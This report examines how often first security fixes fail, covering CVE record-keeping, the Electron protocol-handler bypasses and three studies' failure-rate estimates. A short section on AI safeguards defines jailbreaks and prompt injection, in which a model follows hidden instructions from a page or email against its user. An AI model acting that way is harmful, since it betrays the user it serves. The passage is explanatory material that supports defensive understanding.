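# How often first security fixes fail, in software and in AI safeguards

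## What a security fix is and how it can fail

A security fix, or patch, is a change to software meant to remove a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the system's owner does not allow, such as reading private data, running commands on someone else's computer or crashing it. Some fixes fail because an attacker finds another way to reach the same weakness, or because the new code breaks something that worked before. The developers then have to write another fix.

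The first fix is the first change that developers release or commit to remove a given vulnerability. A follow-up fix is a later change they make because the first fix was faulty. Companies that run AI systems go through a similar cycle when people find ways around a model's safeguards, but no single line of code is at fault, and the fix may be a round of retraining or a new filter.

### From report to installation

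A researcher or user who finds a vulnerability usually first tells the supplier, the company or open-source project that maintains the software. The report often includes a proof of concept, an input or program that shows an attacker can exploit the vulnerability. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. For 78.8% of the vulnerabilities, the developers had committed a fix by the estimated day of public disclosure, which suggests that they had found the problem themselves or been told privately. The other 21.2% were still unfixed when they became public, and about a quarter of those remained unfixed 30 days later.

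Along the way, the vulnerability gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and the public entry under that number is called its CVE record. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign the number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign it. If the supplier is not a CNA, the supplier or, failing that, the finder can request a number from MITRE, the US non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat. A CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of making the number public and must do so within 72.

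The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and patch links to CVE records. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a much shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

A repair starts as a commit, a recorded change to the source code with its own identifier. Most users wait to install it until the next release, a numbered version that bundles many commits. Meanwhile, anyone can read the repair if the code repository is public. Li and Paxson found that developers had committed nearly 70% of patches before disclosure, and that for over half of the vulnerabilities the gap between commit and disclosure was longer than a week. An attacker who watches the repository can study the repair during that time and attack systems that do not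 have it yet.

An advisory is published with the release or shortly after it. This is a notice from a vendor, project or database that names the vulnerability and the versions that fix it. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reproduces a short one for CVE-2021-32648. It describes the danger (someone who knows an administrator's username can gain access through the password-reset form) and lists the two repaired versions, along with two commits that users who cannot upgrade should apply by hand.

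A security fix has no effect on a user's machine until someone installs the new version. If the flaw is in a component, the makers of each application built on it must first add the repaired component to their own product and release that update.

### Faulty fixes and harmless second commits

An incomplete fix leaves some way to exploit the original vulnerability. Qi and colleagues give the example of CVE-2012-0038, in a Linux kernel file system, where an oversized count could cause an overflow. The first fix rejected any count above a maximum. But the code stored the count as a signed integer, so a large enough value became negative and passed the check. Developers changed the variable to an unsigned type 18 days later.

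A regressive fix introduces a new error, whether or not the error is a security hole. CVE-2018-7191, also in Linux, allowed a network device with an illegal name to crash the kernel. The developer added a check on the name but misread the checking function's return value. Any value of zero or more meant success, but the new code accepted only zero, so it rejected most valid names, which was itself a denial-of-service problem. The term "faulty fix" covers both kinds, and four of the 50 vulnerabilities whose histories Li and Paxson read by hand had a fix that was both.

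Not all researchers use these terms. Qi and colleagues write "bug-introducing" where Li and Paxson write "regressive". Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, call a patch "unreliable" if a later commit reworks the same lines. Their term therefore also covers patches where the later commit only tidied the code.

A second commit for the same CVE record is weak evidence that the first one failed. In 830 of the 1,646 records with more than one patch that Qi and colleagues classified, developers had made the fix separately in different branches or projects. A branch is a parallel line of development, often an older version that the project still supports, and one commit cannot go into two branches at once. For CVE-2022-25858, in a JavaScript tool, the developers fixed version 5 and then carried the fix back to version 4,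 whose code was laid out differently. The fix for version 5 was sound, though users of version 4 had to wait for theirs.

In another 128 records, the extra commit was for documentation, such as a changelog entry or a test, and did not affect whether the software was safe. In 16 records, the developers released a temporary workaround before the full fix. Chamilo, a learning platform, had a flaw that let attackers upload harmful files (CVE-2023-4226). Its developers first blocked direct access to the upload directories, and 16 days later they released code that filtered the uploads. A workaround like this is meant to reduce the risk temporarily, so it does not count as a failed first fix. The distinction depends on what the developers intended, which commit messages do not always make clear.

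Li and Paxson set aside another harmless pattern, which they call piecewise fixes. They found several commits for each of 682 vulnerabilities. For 242 of these vulnerabilities, all the commits were made within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson took them to be parts of a single repair.

A bypass is an attack that reaches the original flaw despite the fix, while a variant is a separate flaw that closely resembles one already fixed. The negative count in the Linux file system was a bypass, since it passed the check that the developers had added. CVE-2012-6537 is closer to a set of variants. Three functions in one Linux source file leaked information because each handled a data structure without clearing it first, and developers added the same one-line repair to each function in a separate commit. Repairing one function stopped its leak, but the others kept leaking until they were repaired too.

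All three of those functions share a CVE number, so CVE numbers are a poor guide to the difference. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and a single number if it is unsure whether they can. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may assign a new number to the remaining flaw or keep the old one.

### Electron's list of forbidden options

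Electron is a framework for building desktop applications with web technology, and it includes the Chromium browser engine. *Critical Vulnerability in Electron on Windows* (2018), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, listed Skype, Slack and Signal among the applications potentially at risk.

A Windows application can register itself as the handler for its own kind of link, such as one beginning with myapp://. When someone follows such a link in a browser, Windows starts the application and passes it the whole link as a parameter. CVE-2018-1000006, disclosed in early 2018, allowed a malicious web page to word the link so that part of it was treated as an extra start-up option. An attacker could use one of Chromium's options to launch a program of their choice.

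The Electron team released the first fix on 22 January 2018, in versions 1.8.2-beta.4, 1.7.11 and 1.6.16. The security firm Doyensec later reviewed the code, and its *Electron Windows Protocol Handler MITM/RCE (bypass for CVE-2018-1000006 fix)* (2018) explains how the fix worked. The program went through its start-up parameters in order. After it found a link, it checked every later parameter against a list of forbidden options and refused to start if any matched.

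The comparison was case-sensitive, so an attacker could write a forbidden option with capital letters and it would take effect without matching the list. On 31 January, nine days after the first fix, the team released a follow-up fix in versions 1.8.2-beta.5, 1.7.12 and 1.6.17. The gap has its own identifier, CVE-2018-1000118, and NVD's *CVE-2018-1000118 Detail* (2018) attributes it to "an incomplete fix for CVE-2018-1000006". Woo and colleagues, who open with this case, mistakenly call the list case-insensitive.

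The list still lacked a Chromium option, which Doyensec found. The option rewrites the addresses an application connects to, so an attacker could use it to send the application's web traffic through their own server. A Google researcher had reported the same issue a few days earlier, and the team released a longer list on 16 May, almost four months after the first fix. Both the capital letters and the missing entry were bypasses because each let a web page insert options into the start-up command, which was the original flaw.

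The public notices lagged behind the code. CERT-EU's advisory of 29 January, published two days before the follow-up fix, listed only versions older than the first fix as affected, and its revision history shows no later update. Launchpad's *CVE 2018-1000006*, which copies the original CVE text, also lists the 22 January versions as fixed. MITRE dates the second CVE number to 23 February, more than three weeks after the follow-up fix, and the NVD listed it on 7 March. Electron's own advisory, *Protocol Handler Vulnerability Fix*, now names the 31 January versions, which still lacked the entry that the team added in May.

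The same advisory contains a workaround for developers who could not upgrade. They could add a marker to the start-up command, and Chromium would read no options after it. According to Doyensec, only applications without that marker were vulnerable to the attack it reported in May, so the workaround held up better than the first two fixes.

### Safeguards on AI systems

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have several kinds of safeguards. Safety training changes the model itself, using examples or feedback that favour refusing harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that score text. An input classifier checks what the user sends, an output classifier checks what the model writes, and either can stop the exchange. System instructions are text that a company places before the conversation to set how the model should behave. Tool permissions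 limit what the model can do besides writing, such as which files it can open and whether a person has to approve an email before it goes out. With account monitoring, the company looks for signs of misuse across a customer's activity and can suspend the account.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a forbidden request written as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and a model that reads the material follows them against its user's interests. An AI mitigation is a change to the model, or to the filters, monitoring or permissions around it, that is meant to stop a known kind of misuse or attack. Researchers usually measure a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed against it in a given test. The test is harder if it uses an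 adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows the defence and is trying to beat it. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE number solely on the basis that a product uses AI. It also should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier that misses some jailbreaks seems to be imperfect detection of this kind, so many failures of AI safeguards probably never get a CVE record.

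### Three questions about failure

To find what share of fixes fail, a researcher takes all the fixes from a set of projects and counts the faulty ones. Li and Paxson, for example, estimate that about 7% are incomplete.

The share of fixes that fail is different from the share of newly found bugs that are failed fixes. To measure the second, one starts with bugs that researchers report or attackers use, such as those in the KEV catalog, and checks which of them an earlier fix should have closed. The second share can be far higher than the first. Suppose developers fix 1,000 vulnerabilities but leave 50 of them partly open, and attackers then use 20 new bugs, five of which bypass those 50 fixes. Only 5% of the fixes were incomplete, but 25% of the attacked bugs trace back to an incomplete fix. Attackers have some reason to look for these bypasses, because a published fix shows them which code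 was weak before.

A failed fix can stay uncorrected for months. In Li and Paxson's hand-checked sample, the median wait for the next commit was 181.5 days for incomplete fixes and 33 days for regressive ones. The difference is plausible because users notice when software stops working but may not notice a remaining vulnerability, though the sample held only 26 incomplete and 17 regressive cases. Woo and colleagues searched 8,100 patches automatically, checked the hits by hand, and found a median delay of 64 days and a mean of 168. Their figures include commits that only tidied the code as well as security repairs. Both studies leave out faulty fixes that nobody has corrected yet, so the real delays are probably longer.

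## How faulty fixes are recorded

Researchers can count a faulty fix only if someone has documented it. Some faulty fixes appear in the CVE list or in vendors' advisories, but many appear only in the history of a code repository. People usually write these entries to tell users what to install or other developers what a commit does, and few write them to record that a fix failed.

The table lists the usual traces, roughly from the easiest to find to the hardest.

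| Trace | Who writes it | What a researcher can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A new CVE record that names the old one, often with the words "incomplete fix for CVE-" and a number | The CNA | Both flaws, the link between them and the dates of both records |
| A second patch link on the old CVE record | The CNA or the NVD | Both commits and their dates, but not the reason for the second |
| A new CVE record that does not name the old one | The CNA | The second flaw; the link only by comparing code or affected versions |
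| An edited advisory | The vendor, project or database that published it | The corrected version numbers; the earlier ones only from a revision history or an archived copy |
| A re-released update | The vendor | A new version number and date, and the reason if the release notes give it |
| A later commit that names the earlier one | The developer of the follow-up fix | Both code changes, their dates and often the reason |
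| A later commit that does not name the earlier one | The developer of the follow-up fix | The link only by examining the code |
| Nothing | No one | Nothing, until someone tests the fix |

### Traces in databases, advisories and code

The most helpful records, such as the second Electron record, CVE-2018-1000118, give the CVE number of the flaw that the first fix left open. Often there is no second record, and the follow-up commit is just another link on the old one. Qi and colleagues found 641 CVE records that list an incomplete fix together with its follow-up.

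In 127 records, one of these patch links led to the commit that had introduced the vulnerability, which the NVD does not label differently from a repair. Other records leave out a relevant commit. For example, CVE-2023-40173 links to two commits but omits one made between them, which changed the rules for email addresses in the user database. The repaired code checks those addresses, so a user who applies only the two listed commits may end up with code that is incompatible with the database.

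Vendors often correct an advisory by editing the page, which can remove the evidence of an earlier fix because readers then see only the corrected version numbers. The CVE Program suggests archiving as one way for CNAs to keep such pages available, and researchers can compare the copies where someone has archived them. A re-released update does have its own version or build number, but it does not by itself lead to a new CVE record, because CNAs should assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities, not fixes.

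Code repositories can give a more exact trace. When Linux kernel developers repair a bug, they add a standard "Fixes:" tag to the commit message. The tag gives the start of the identifier and the title of the commit that introduced the bug. For a regressive fix, that should be the first fix. For an incomplete fix, the developer may instead point to the much older commit that created the vulnerability, and then the tag doesn't show that anyone had tried to repair it before. Most of these tags are unrelated to failed security fixes, so a researcher has to start from a list of known security fixes and look for later commits whose tags point to them.

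Developers often don't identify the first fix when they rework it. Woo and colleagues found 557 pairs of commits in which the later one reworked a published security patch. Only 72 of the later commits included the first fix's CVE number or the start of its commit identifier. The same developer wrote both commits in 46% of the pairs, so forgetting who made the first fix cannot fully explain the missing references.

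A faulty fix may leave little record outside the code, as happened with the database program Redis. Redis included a library with an integer overflow, CVE-2021-32762. The first fix caused a memory leak because it let a function end early without releasing memory it had reserved. The developers reverted that fix and wrote another that fixed both problems. Nobody gave the leak a CVE number, and the record for the overflow did not include the replacement fix. Woo and colleagues asked the Redis team to add it, and they were still discussing the request when the study went to press.

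They made a similar request to the Linux kernel team about CVE-2022-26490, a buffer overflow. The first fix added a length check, but a later commit repaired a memory leak in the same code. Woo and colleagues class the first fix as incomplete, although a leak is a different fault from an overflow. The follow-up has no CVE record or advisory, so a researcher has to judge from the code alone whether the first fix was incomplete.

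### When a faulty fix gets its own CVE number

After an incomplete fix, a CNA can assign a new CVE number or use an existing one. Rule 4.2.8 of the current CNA rules (version 4.2.0, in effect since 25 August 2026) uses only "MAY" for this decision, which marks a free choice, rather than "SHOULD" for a recommendation or "MUST" for a duty. The wording is the same in the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, which date from May 2025.

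The rules are firmer about regressive fixes. If the first fix creates a new vulnerability that developers can repair separately, the CNA should give it its own number. If the first fix breaks a feature without affecting security, the CNA should not treat the fault as a vulnerability, so the fault gets no number. The CVE list will then show the failure only if someone adds the follow-up commit to the old record.

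A CNA that assigns a new CVE number does not have to mention the old one. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs explain how numbers and fixes relate "when useful or necessary", which they can do in the record's description or references. Rule 4.2.9 has an outdated cross-reference to this advice. It cites rule 4.1.15, but in version 4.2.0 the advice is in rule 4.1.14 and there is no rule 4.1.15.

Qi and colleagues refer to the assignment rules as version 3.0, but the passage they quote matches rule 4.2.13 of the current version word for word. That rule covers a single vulnerability that affects several products, not incomplete fixes. CNAs must assign one CVE number if the products share the vulnerable code, and should assign different numbers if they are unsure. The rule is one reason some CVE records contain patches from more than one project.

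CNAs used to have less freedom with incomplete fixes. In guidance for numbers assigned before public disclosure, the CVE Program (2014) told CNAs to give a flaw its own number if it resulted from an incomplete fix for another flaw, or if the other flaw's fix had introduced it. The guidance gives the reason when discussing a related case, in which a fixed flaw returns in a later version. By then, users and their security tools have linked the old number to the old versions and installed its patch. A new number is a "signal" that they have to do something else.

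By 2018 the instruction was less direct. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* did not mention incomplete fixes. Their test was whether developers could fix one bug independently of the others, and a common sign of this was that the bug affected a different version of the product. Incomplete fixes will often meet this test, because the remaining flaw affects the version that was supposed to be safe.

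Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, if one number turned out to cover several vulnerabilities, the CNA was to assign further numbers and put a note in each record pointing to the others. CNAs may still split a record this way, but the current rule on splitting does not require the notes.

Such changes make it risky to compare different periods. CNAs must not apply new rules to existing records, so the CVE list contains records made under different practices. Among CVE records with several patches, Qi and colleagues found none issued after 2020 in which the first patch had introduced a new vulnerability. They note that this coincides with a stronger emphasis on assigning new numbers. If that is the cause, developers may make the mistake as often as before, but CNAs now record it under a separate number, so it will not appear in a study of records with several patches.

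Some faulty fixes are missing from the CVE list because developers catch them early. The 2018 rules excluded bugs in commits if developers fixed them before the next release. The current rules recommend against assigning numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. How this applies to open-source code is less clear, since anyone can download an unreleased commit. A study of CVE records would probably miss a faulty first fix that was corrected before release, but a study of commits would count it.

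### How many pairs the databases connect

Woo and colleagues tried to measure how often the public databases record that a patch needed a follow-up. The 557 pairs came from 476 of the patches in their sample, all of which were on GitHub.

For each pair, they searched CVE records twice, once for a description containing the CVE number of the vulnerability that the first patch was meant to fix, and once for a reference containing the identifier of the follow-up commit. The search by CVE number found 35 records and the search by commit found 54, with three records found by both. At least one search found a record for 86 of the 557 pairs, or 15.4%.

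The search by commit is lenient, since a pair can pass if someone added the follow-up commit to the old record without explaining why it was needed. But both searches fail if a new CVE record leaves out the old number and links to the vendor's advisory instead of the commit, though a person who read the advisory might still see the connection. The search by commit is impossible for closed-source software, so a researcher has to rely on what the vendor and the CNA chose to write.

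The 15.4% is too low as an estimate for all faulty fixes because Woo and colleagues had already set aside the pairs that CVE records describe with the phrase "incomplete fix for CVE". They had found 488 such pairs, 236 of them with patches they could examine as code. Adding those 236 back raises the share of pairs that the databases connect to 322 of 793, or about 41%, which still leaves more than half unconnected. This figure is rough because the 236 pairs came from the whole CVE list, not just the GitHub sample.

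Since some of the later commits only tidied the code, Woo and colleagues also picked out 354 that they considered security-related. Each message identified the first fix or contained one of six keywords, such as "fix", "bug" and "incorrect". The databases listed only 45 of these commits (12.7%), no higher a share than for the rest. Developers also use words like "fix" and "bug" for ordinary errors, so the 354 probably include some changes unrelated to security.

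### Users who stop at the first fix

A vulnerability scanner typically compares the software versions on a machine with the versions that CVE records and advisories list as affected or fixed. If those sources still list a faulty first fix as sufficient, the scanner reports the machine as safe even though an attacker can still get in. A scanner that relied on the original CVE text for Electron would have accepted version 1.7.11, which was still open to the capital-letter bypass.

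If a faulty fix gets its own CVE number, a vulnerability scanner can report the version with that fix as vulnerable even if nobody corrects the old record. If the CVE Numbering Authority keeps the old number instead, it has to update the record, and the scanner's maker has to notice the update. An administrator who has already marked the old number as dealt with may have no reason to look at it again. Separate numbers also let vendors tell customers exactly which update belongs to which number.

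A new CVE number that doesn't refer to the old one meets most of the customer's needs, since the customer mainly has to know what to install next. It is much less useful for measuring how often a vendor's fixes fail. Vendors may also have a reason to leave out the connection, because a label such as "incomplete fix" is bad publicity. Qi and colleagues suggest that concern for their reputation may have led some vendors to assign fewer CVE numbers when the rules gave vendors' opinions more weight.

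Developers who copy code from other projects can be misled just as scanners can, because they may copy the published fix into their own version and never hear of the follow-up. Woo and colleagues searched the latest versions, as of November 2022, of 2,000 popular C and C++ projects for functions that had the first fix but not the later one. They found 302 such functions in 95 projects. The search allowed for changes in names, types and formatting but not for further edits, so it would have missed more heavily adapted copies.

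Some of the 302 functions posed no danger because the later commit had only reorganised the code, but others were dangerous. The Greenplum database still had part of an integer overflow, the FreeBSD operating system had part of a flaw that let a program read beyond a buffer, and the animation program OpenToonz had part of a denial-of-service flaw. The public databases included none of the three follow-up fixes. All three teams said they would fix the problem in later updates.

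Correcting the records takes time that maintainers may prefer to spend on code. The record for CVE-2022-2522, in the text editor vim, links to two commits, one of which is unrelated to the vulnerability. The two are adjacent in the project's history, so a researcher who counted patch links could mistake them for a first fix and a follow-up. When a user pointed out the error, vim's maintainer replied with the commit he thought was right. He added that he never used those identifiers, because the project has readable patch numbers.

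The CNA then asked whether he would like the record updated. "Whatever," he answered. "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping." The wrong link stayed in the NVD. Qi and colleagues say that he declined to correct it, but he sounds more indifferent than opposed, and the CNA already had what it needed to make the change. There was also a lot of bookkeeping for Vim, which has 190 vulnerabilities with a single patch in their data, more than all but three other projects.

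According to the CVE Program, CNAs should correct material errors and update a record when important information changes, such as when a fix becomes available. When deciding whether to update a record, they should also consider the cost, the record's age and the value of the new information. By these criteria, adding a follow-up fix for an old flaw in a little-used program could easily be a low priority.

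Woo and colleagues propose that vulnerability reporting should continue after the first patch, so that databases also include later commits. Developers and analysts now have no obligation to keep reporting. The proposal would close many of the gaps in the records, but maintainers would have to do much of the extra work. As a smaller step, CNAs could cite the earlier CVE number whenever they assign a new one to what remains of the same flaw. This would add one clause to the description, but it would not cover follow-up fixes that are never reported to a CNA.

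## Estimating the failure rate from code histories

To estimate how often first fixes fail, researchers need a large set of first fixes and a way to tell which ones were faulty. Testing thousands of old fixes by hand would take too long, so they search code histories for later commits that corrected a first fix. Identifying these commits is difficult because developers also change repaired code for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability.

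*Unveiling the Characteristics and Impact of Security Patch Evolution* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2024) followed the repaired code for 1,046 vulnerabilities in ten frequently updated C and C++ projects. For 81.1% of the vulnerabilities, developers later changed the repaired code or other code connected with it. For 29.6%, the first change came within 90 days. One example is CVE-2015-3138, a crash in the network-monitoring program tcpdump. A developer repaired it in March 2015 by changing one condition. Another developer altered the same line twice in December 2017, and in September 2020 the original developer deleted it and added a different check. These edits alone don't show whether the 2015 fix was faulty.

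Li and Paxson, Woo and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues each narrow down the later commits differently. Their estimates of the share of faulty fixes range from about 3% to 11%.

### Commits that mention the first fix

Li and Paxson started with a copy of the NVD from December 2016. Of its 80,741 vulnerabilities, 3,094 had links to repairs that they could retrieve from public code repositories. Their estimate is therefore based on about 4% of the vulnerabilities in the database, all in open-source software. To check the links, they read 100 random linked commits, and all 100 repaired the right vulnerability.

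The NVD listed more than one commit in the same repository for 11.5% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson expected this figure to be too low, since NVD analysts are unlikely to keep following a vulnerability after they publish its record. They searched each project's history for commit messages that contained the CVE number or the first seven characters of a known fix's identifier, ignoring merges and exact copies of an earlier change. This raised the number of vulnerabilities with more than one commit to 682, or 22.0%.

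Li and Paxson then set aside the 242 piecewise fixes, those made within 24 hours. In a 2018 summary, they give a different reason for this than in the original paper, saying that the developers quickly resolved any problem. By this reasoning, some of the 242 first fixes may have been faulty for a few hours.

That left 440 vulnerabilities, 14.2% of the total. Li and Paxson picked 50 of them at random and read their commits. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete, in 17 it was regressive, and four of these cases were both. The other 11 had only harmless extra commits, such as added tests or documentation. If the 50 are typical of the 440, the shares of all 3,094 vulnerabilities are:

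- **incomplete:** 14.2% × 26/50 = 7.4%
- **regressive:** 14.2% × 17/50 = 4.8%
- **faulty in either way:** 14.2% × 39/50 = 11.1%

Li and Paxson round the first two figures to 7% and 5%. Four fixes had both faults, so the sample contained 26 + 17 − 4 = 39 faulty fixes, or about 11%. Adding the two percentages gives 12% because it counts those four fixes twice.

A different random sample of 50 could have given a noticeably different result. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, is

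(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.52 and n = 50, the interval for the 440 vulnerabilities runs from 38.5% to 65.2%. Multiplying both ends by 14.2% gives a range of about 5.5% to 9.3% for incomplete fixes among all 3,094. The same calculation gives 3.2% to 6.8% for regressive fixes and 9.2% to 12.4% for faulty fixes of either kind.

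These intervals account only for sampling error. The extrapolation assumes that the first fix was sound for all 242 vulnerabilities with same-day commits and for all 2,412 with only one known commit. If all 242 same-day cases were faulty, the combined share would rise from 11.1% to 18.9%. If instead 5% of the single-commit fixes were faulty, it would rise to about 15%. Errors in these assumptions can only make the estimate too low, and Li and Paxson call it conservative.

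Woo and colleagues compare their own 476 unreliable patches with 43 that Li and Paxson found among 4,000. The comparison is misleading because Li and Paxson read the commits for only 50 vulnerabilities, and the figure of 43 double-counts the four cases with both faults.

### Commits that rework the same lines

A developer can correct a first fix without mentioning it in the commit message, and then a search like Li and Paxson's will probably miss the correction. Woo and colleagues looked for evidence in the code instead. They began with 236 pairs of patches that CVE records already described as an incomplete fix and its follow-up. In 169 pairs (72%), the follow-up reworked lines that the first fix had changed, in the same function. They turned this pattern into three conditions and checked the commits made after each of 8,100 published patches:

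1. Both commits change the same function. Developers sometimes rename or move functions, so a match needs either the same name or enough lines in common.
2. Both commits change the same place in that function. The block of code that the later commit changes has to include an existing line close to the first fix's changes, normally within three lines.
3. The later commit undoes part of the first fix, by deleting a line that it added or restoring a line that it deleted.

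Of the two Linux examples from earlier, this method would find only CVE-2018-7191, the faulty check on device names. Its follow-up replaced a line that the first fix had added, so it satisfies all three conditions. The follow-up for CVE-2012-0038, the negative count, fails the third condition because it changed a line that the first fix had not touched.

Woo and colleagues found matches for 476 patches, or 5.9%. They checked every match by hand but counted it as correct if the later commit had changed the same place again. They did not require evidence that the first fix had left a vulnerability or caused an error. The 5.9% is therefore the share of patches that developers reworked, and some of those patches were sound.

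To find the security corrections, they used the commit-message test described earlier, which accepts a reference to the first fix or a keyword such as "fix" or "bug". Only 239 of the 476 patches had a follow-up that passed, which is 3.0% of the 8,100. The remaining follow-ups mostly reorganised code, removed unneeded code or repaired compilation errors. The test lets in some ordinary repairs and misses security corrections whose messages neither refer to the first fix nor contain any of the six keywords.

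The 3.0% is also too low because Woo and colleagues left out cases like the other 28% of the known pairs, in which the follow-up changed a different part of the function or a different function. Most of these pairs had no clear pattern for a program to look for. If the unknown pairs are like the known ones, the 239 patches are only about 72% of the total, which would be about 334, or 4.1% of the 8,100.

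Woo and colleagues also excluded the known pairs from their count because they were looking for failures that the public databases did not mention. That makes sense for a study of disclosure, but a failure rate should include the known pairs. It is unclear how many of the 236 first fixes were among the 8,100 patches. If all of them were, the total would be about 570, or 7.0% of the patches. So roughly 4% to 7% of patches had security-related follow-ups, provided that the keywords pick out the right commits.

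Three projects account for 70% of the 476 reworked patches, although the full set of patches came from 2,538 repositories. Linux had 152, the remote-desktop program rdesktop had 114 and the image-processing program ImageMagick had 66. In Li and Paxson's sample, by contrast, the 50 vulnerabilities were spread over 42 repositories.

The rate also varied by programming language and type of flaw, so the 5.9% average is a poor guide to any particular project. More than 90% of the reworked patches were in C or C++ projects, which supplied 4,420 of the 8,100 patches, so developers reworked nearly 10% of the C and C++ patches but at most 1.3% of the patches in other languages. For cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web applications, Woo and colleagues found only five reworked patches out of 1,034. They suggest that developers know the standard repairs for this flaw well, while memory-handling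 errors, which are common in C and C++, are harder to fix in one attempt.

### Several patches on one CVE record

Qi and colleagues collected 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches from the NVD, using data up to May 2025. They counted only commit links that the NVD labels as patches and merged links that led to the same commit. This left 1,646 vulnerabilities (6.6%) with more than one patch.

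Three security researchers read 100 of these cases to develop categories. Each then classified all 1,646 cases, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They classed 641 (2.6% of the 25,113 vulnerabilities) as having an incomplete fix and 119 (0.5%) as having a fix that introduced a new bug. A vulnerability can be in both categories, so the combined share of faulty fixes is between 2.6% and 3.0%.

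Qi and colleagues have a separate category for vulnerabilities that developers repaired in several places within the same branch. Some of its 30 cases could also count as incomplete fixes, if the first commit left other places vulnerable. Including all 30 would raise the share of incomplete fixes only to 2.7%.

The researchers read every case with several patches, so their figures do not have the sampling uncertainty of Li and Paxson's. But those figures include many quick corrections that Li and Paxson would have excluded. The table shows the time from the first patch to the last.

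| Time from first to last patch | Incomplete fixes | Bug-introducing fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 336 | 48 |
| 1 to 30 days | 145 | 43 |
| 30 to 360 days | 33 | 5 |
| More than 360 days | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 518 | 97 |

The totals are lower than the 641 and 119 in the main classification, and Qi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Of the 518 incomplete fixes with a known interval, developers completed 336, or 65%, within a day. Excluding those under Li and Paxson's rule would leave 182, or 0.7% of the 25,113 vulnerabilities. The rate would be about 0.9% if the incomplete fixes missing from the interval data follow the same pattern.

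Whether a same-day correction should count depends on how people get their software. Someone who installs the next release may receive both commits together and never run the faulty version. A developer who copies the first commit into another project as soon as it appears could miss the correction.

### Why the estimates differ

| | Li and Paxson | Woo and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
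| Starting set | 3,094 vulnerabilities | 8,100 patches | 25,113 vulnerabilities |
| Collected up to | December 2016 | March 2023 | May 2025 |
| Link between first fix and follow-up | NVD links and commit messages | Reworked lines of code | NVD links labelled as patches |
| Minimum gap | 24 hours | None | None |
| Evidence of failure | Reading a sample of 50 | Reworked lines; commit messages for security | Reading all 1,646 cases |
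| Result | 11.1% faulty, including 7.4% incomplete | 5.9% reworked, 3.0% with a security-related follow-up | 2.6% to 3.0% faulty, including 2.6% incomplete |

Li and Paxson define an incomplete fix much as Qi and colleagues do, so their definitions cannot explain most of the large difference between their estimates. Their different minimum gaps cannot explain it either, because applying the 24-hour rule to both moves the estimates even further apart. The next table breaks each estimate into steps under that rule. The figures for Qi and colleagues are approximate because their interval table can count a vulnerability in more than one category.

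| | Li and Paxson | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with several commits | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| Share of those with commits more than a day apart | 65% | 32% |
| Share of the remainder with an incomplete first fix | 52% | 38% |
| Incomplete fixes among all vulnerabilities | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The biggest difference is in the first row, and much of it comes from where the researchers looked for follow-ups. Li and Paxson searched commit messages, which nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities with several commits, from 11.5% to 22.0%. Qi and colleagues used only the NVD. They also counted only links that the NVD had labelled as patches, while Li and Paxson accepted other links to commits. This may explain part of the remaining gap between 11.5% and 6.6%.

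The figures for Linux also suggest that the NVD is missing many follow-ups. Woo and colleagues found 152 reworked Linux patches in code up to 2023. Qi and colleagues, with two more years of data, list only 84 Linux fixes with several patches of any kind. Some of the 152 were probably just tidied up later, but the NVD links are still unlikely to give a complete count.

Searching commit messages also misses follow-ups. Only 72 of the 557 follow-ups that Woo and colleagues found mention the first fix in a way that Li and Paxson's search would detect. That is about one in eight. Among follow-ups classed as security-related, it is about one in five. Projects write commit messages differently, so these proportions can't simply be used to scale up Li and Paxson's estimate, but they suggest that there are many undetected faulty fixes among the 2,412 vulnerabilities with only one known commit.

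The choice of source affects the share of regressive fixes even more. Regressive fixes made up 34% of Li and Paxson's sample but only 7% of the vulnerabilities with several patches in Qi and colleagues' data. When a first fix breaks an ordinary feature, the developer who repairs the feature has little reason to report the repair to a vulnerability database. The developer is more likely to mention the earlier commit in the code history, because other developers need to know what went wrong.

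Recent fixes also lower all three estimates, because there has been less time to find their faults. In Li and Paxson's sample, half of the incomplete fixes took longer than about six months to correct. If that is typical, their December 2016 data would show fewer than half of the eventual corrections for fixes made in the second half of 2016. Their data are weighted towards recent vulnerabilities, which makes this effect stronger. Woo and colleagues also found a somewhat lower share of reworked patches among recent vulnerabilities, which they attribute to fewer later commits.

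The failure rates and the delays both leave out faulty fixes that nobody has corrected, including fixes in abandoned projects and fixes with a remaining weakness that only attackers know about.

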